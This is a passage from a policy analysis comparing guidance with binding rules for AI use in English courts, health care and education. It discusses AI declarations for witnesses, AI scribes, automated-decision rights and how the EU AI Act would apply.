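The inquiry's reasoning suggests two questions for other sectors: whether an identifiable person already answers for the work, and whether anyone could detect a problem later. For lawyers' citations, the answer to both is yes. Nobody could detect a problem later in an A level essay written at home, which is why Ofqual is now considering changes to its rules. A doctor is responsible for a clinical note, but once the practice deletes the recording, nobody can check what the patient said. On this reasoning, the case for a binding rule to keep recordings for a set period is stronger than the case for requiring lawyers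 to declare their use of AI.

### What only a binding rule can do

A practice direction applies to everyone who brings or defends a claim, including people without a lawyer. Such people account for most of the entries in Matthew Lee's tracker of false citations. The working group left them out of its February proposals because its terms of reference covered lawyers, and because AI may be the only help some of them can get. In October it recommended that the council and the rule committee consider guidance for them "as a matter of urgency". The Bar Council thought any ban on using AI for witness statements should apply to them too, because the same reasons apply.

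People may not follow a rule even when it reaches them. Since late 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required parties to declare AI-generated content in their submissions. Its chief justice, Paul Crampton, said that only "three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 did so, according to CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. If 1% of the filings contained such content, about 280 should have carried a declaration. Crampton also said that when someone asks a conference room who uses AI, more than half the people raise their hands, according to Law360 Canada's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*.

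The English proposal for witnesses is more likely to work than the Canadian rule. In Canada, only people who have used AI must declare it, so a missing declaration could mean that they did not use AI or that they ignored the rule. In England, every witness of fact would sign the same sentence, and the court would notice if it were missing. A witness who signed it knowing it was false could be in contempt of court.

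Sir Colin Birss has suggested another approach, a strict page limit for people without a lawyer when they set out their case, to help judges struggling with claims drafted by AI (Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). Courts could enforce the limit without proving that AI wrote anything. But it would also hurt people with complicated claims who have not used AI, and it would not stop short documents full of invented cases.

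In health care, binding rules can close a gap in the control of suppliers that guidance to doctors cannot. NHS England can keep a company off its registry, but it cannot fine one that sells a poor AI scribe directly to a GP practice. If the scribe only summarises, its maker has no duties under medical device law. Ministers could use their newer power to bind IT suppliers to information standards, and require every scribe maker to keep a safety case whether or not its product is a medical device.

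Exam boards can already disqualify students without a law on AI, so legislation in education is more useful against outsiders, whom the boards cannot punish. The Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022 made it a criminal offence in England to sell essay-writing services to students over 16. Parliament passed it months before ChatGPT appeared, and a general-purpose chatbot company would probably argue that it does not know which of its users are writing coursework. A website that advertised AI-written A level essays would have a much weaker defence.

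Binding rules also have to go through a formal process. NHS England demanded device registration for scribes by letter in June 2025. Ministers would have had to consult before putting the same requirement in regulations, and the MHRA's narrower reading of the law would probably have come out before practices and suppliers acted on NHS England's wider one. Parliamentary scrutiny is limited, though. Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them, and the Commons has not annulled any since 1979. Practice directions need a minister's approval but do not go before Parliament.

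### Rights over automated decisions

Guidance can advise an organisation to treat people fairly, but it gives them no right to demand fair treatment. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK data protection rules on automated decisions. These rules apply when an organisation makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act also relaxed the previous law, which forbade such decisions unless an exception applied. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data.

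These rights would help few of the people in the earlier examples. AQA staff decided the case of the student whose typed religious studies exam looked AI-written, so the decision was not fully automated, even if they relied heavily on the software. A GP who signs off an AI-drafted note is also involved, at least on paper. It is less clear whether a person who clicks "approve" 150 times a day is *meaningfully* involved, and the answer will determine how many decisions the law covers.

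The Information Commissioner's Office could answer this question in a statutory code of practice. While the Act was still a bill, ministers promised to require a code on AI and automated decision-making, and the office included one in its plans in June 2025. It had apparently not issued a final version by early December 2026. Before a code takes effect, a panel has to consider the draft, and either House of Parliament can reject it.

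Breaking the code would not itself be unlawful, but courts and the Information Commissioner would have to take it into account where relevant, much as courts do with the Highway Code. This middle position is useful for AI because a student challenging an exam board, or a patient challenging a hospital, could rely on the code without first persuading a judge that it deserved any weight, which Mr Ali had to do with the guidance on tactile paving.

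### A commission on AI in health care

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework. Alastair Denniston, a professor and eye doctor, is the chair, and Henrietta Hughes, the patient safety commissioner for England, is the deputy chair. A call for evidence from December 2025 to February 2026 covered whether the current rules are adequate, how to keep patients safe as AI products change after sale, and how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, health organisations and clinicians. The commission was due to make its recommendations in 2026.

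The last topic matters most to doctors, because current guidance repeatedly makes the clinician's check the final safeguard. If an AI system can find tumours that radiologists miss, it may be unrealistic to expect a radiologist to catch its mistakes. Only legislation could move some of that responsibility to the manufacturer. The commission can only advise, so ministers would still have to consult and bring amended regulations to Parliament.

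### The same uses under the EU AI Act

The EU has already put binding rules on some uses of AI in all three sectors. The AI Act classes systems by what their makers intend them to do, and places most duties on the "provider", who develops or sells a system, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. The table shows the dates that apply after the EU's postponement.

| Use | Is it high-risk? | From when |
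|---|---|---|
| Marking students' work or steering their learning by the results | Yes, with exceptions for minor supporting tasks | December 2027 |
| Detecting cheating during tests | Yes | December 2027 |
| Inferring students' emotions | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| Medical devices that need an outside body's certificate | Yes | August 2028 |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes | December 2027 |
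| Helping judges to research facts and law or apply the law | Yes, but not purely administrative help | December 2027 |
| Helping lawyers to draft or research | Not on the list | No high-risk duties |

A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, design it so that people can oversee it, and test its accuracy. It must also keep technical documents, report serious incidents and monitor the system after sale. National authorities can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of exam-marking tools assess their own compliance without outside inspection. This resembles NHS England's self-certified registry, but a company that breaks the EU's requirements can be fined as well as excluded.

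The Act can apply to an organisation outside the EU if people use the AI system's output in the EU. An English exam board that let AI mark the papers of students at a British school in Madrid would probably be covered. An English school is not covered merely because it uses AI.

If the UK copied the Act, a school in Leeds that used AI to mark mock exams would have to tell students about the tool, appoint a competent person to oversee it, follow the provider's instructions and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. As a public body, the school would also have to assess the effect on students' rights before first using the tool. Students could ask for an explanation of AI's part in a decision that seriously affected them, even if a teacher had made the final choice. The UK's right is narrower and covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An exam board that used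 software only to flag inconsistent marking by teachers might avoid most of these duties, because the Act exempts some tools that check work a person has already done.

The EU AI Act would change less for a hospital. Its diagnostic software already needs certification, so most of the new work would fall on manufacturers, though the hospital would have to keep logs and assign trained staff to supervise the system. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to leave most of the requirements for medical devices to device law, which would reduce the change further. A plain AI scribe would probably not be high-risk, because it is neither a certified device nor on the Act's list. The EU's binding law therefore leaves the same gap that worries the Royal College of Physicians.

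In the courts, the Act regulates the judge's research tool but not the chatbot a lawyer uses to find cases. If it had applied in London in 2025, neither Haringey Law Centre nor Primus Solicitors would have had any duties under its high-risk rules.

### Arguments against binding rules

Rules can lock in a mistaken view of the technology. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes American federal court officials moving towards shelving their attempt to write rules on AI. Critics object to the burden on lawyers and the slow pace of rulemaking, and they cannot agree on how to define AI. The Civil Justice Council avoided some of these problems by regulating AI's effect on a witness's evidence, an approach that should still make sense when the tools have changed. General wording lasts longer but gives less help to the person who has to sign the declaration,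 as the dispute over "influenced" shows. The committee could keep the rule short and put examples in separate guidance that it could update.

The Bar Council's objection about duplication is strong where the person already has a duty and a regulator who enforces it. A second rule then adds paperwork and may conflict with the first. The objection is weaker for witnesses. Existing rules require a statement to be in the witness's own words, but few witnesses will have read a practice direction, and many would not think of a grammar tool as changing their evidence. If the page they sign repeats the duty, they can read it in a few seconds.

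Binding rules can also keep useful tools out of use, particularly those from small suppliers. Suppose compliance costs £200,000 per product. A company selling to 10,000 schools could recover this by charging each one £20, but a company selling to 100 schools would have to charge £2,000. The smaller company might give up, even if its tool were better. Lawyers and doctors who had to declare their use of AI could also avoid tools that would have saved time or caught an error, because nobody can challenge them about a tool they did not use.

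The burden of a binding rule depends heavily on what it covers. A duty on every AI scribe maker to report serious errors would add little work when nothing had gone wrong, and it would provide information that GP practices can't collect themselves, since each sees only its own notes. Requiring every GP to declare AI use on every letter would take more of their time, and patients would learn little about whether the letter was correct.
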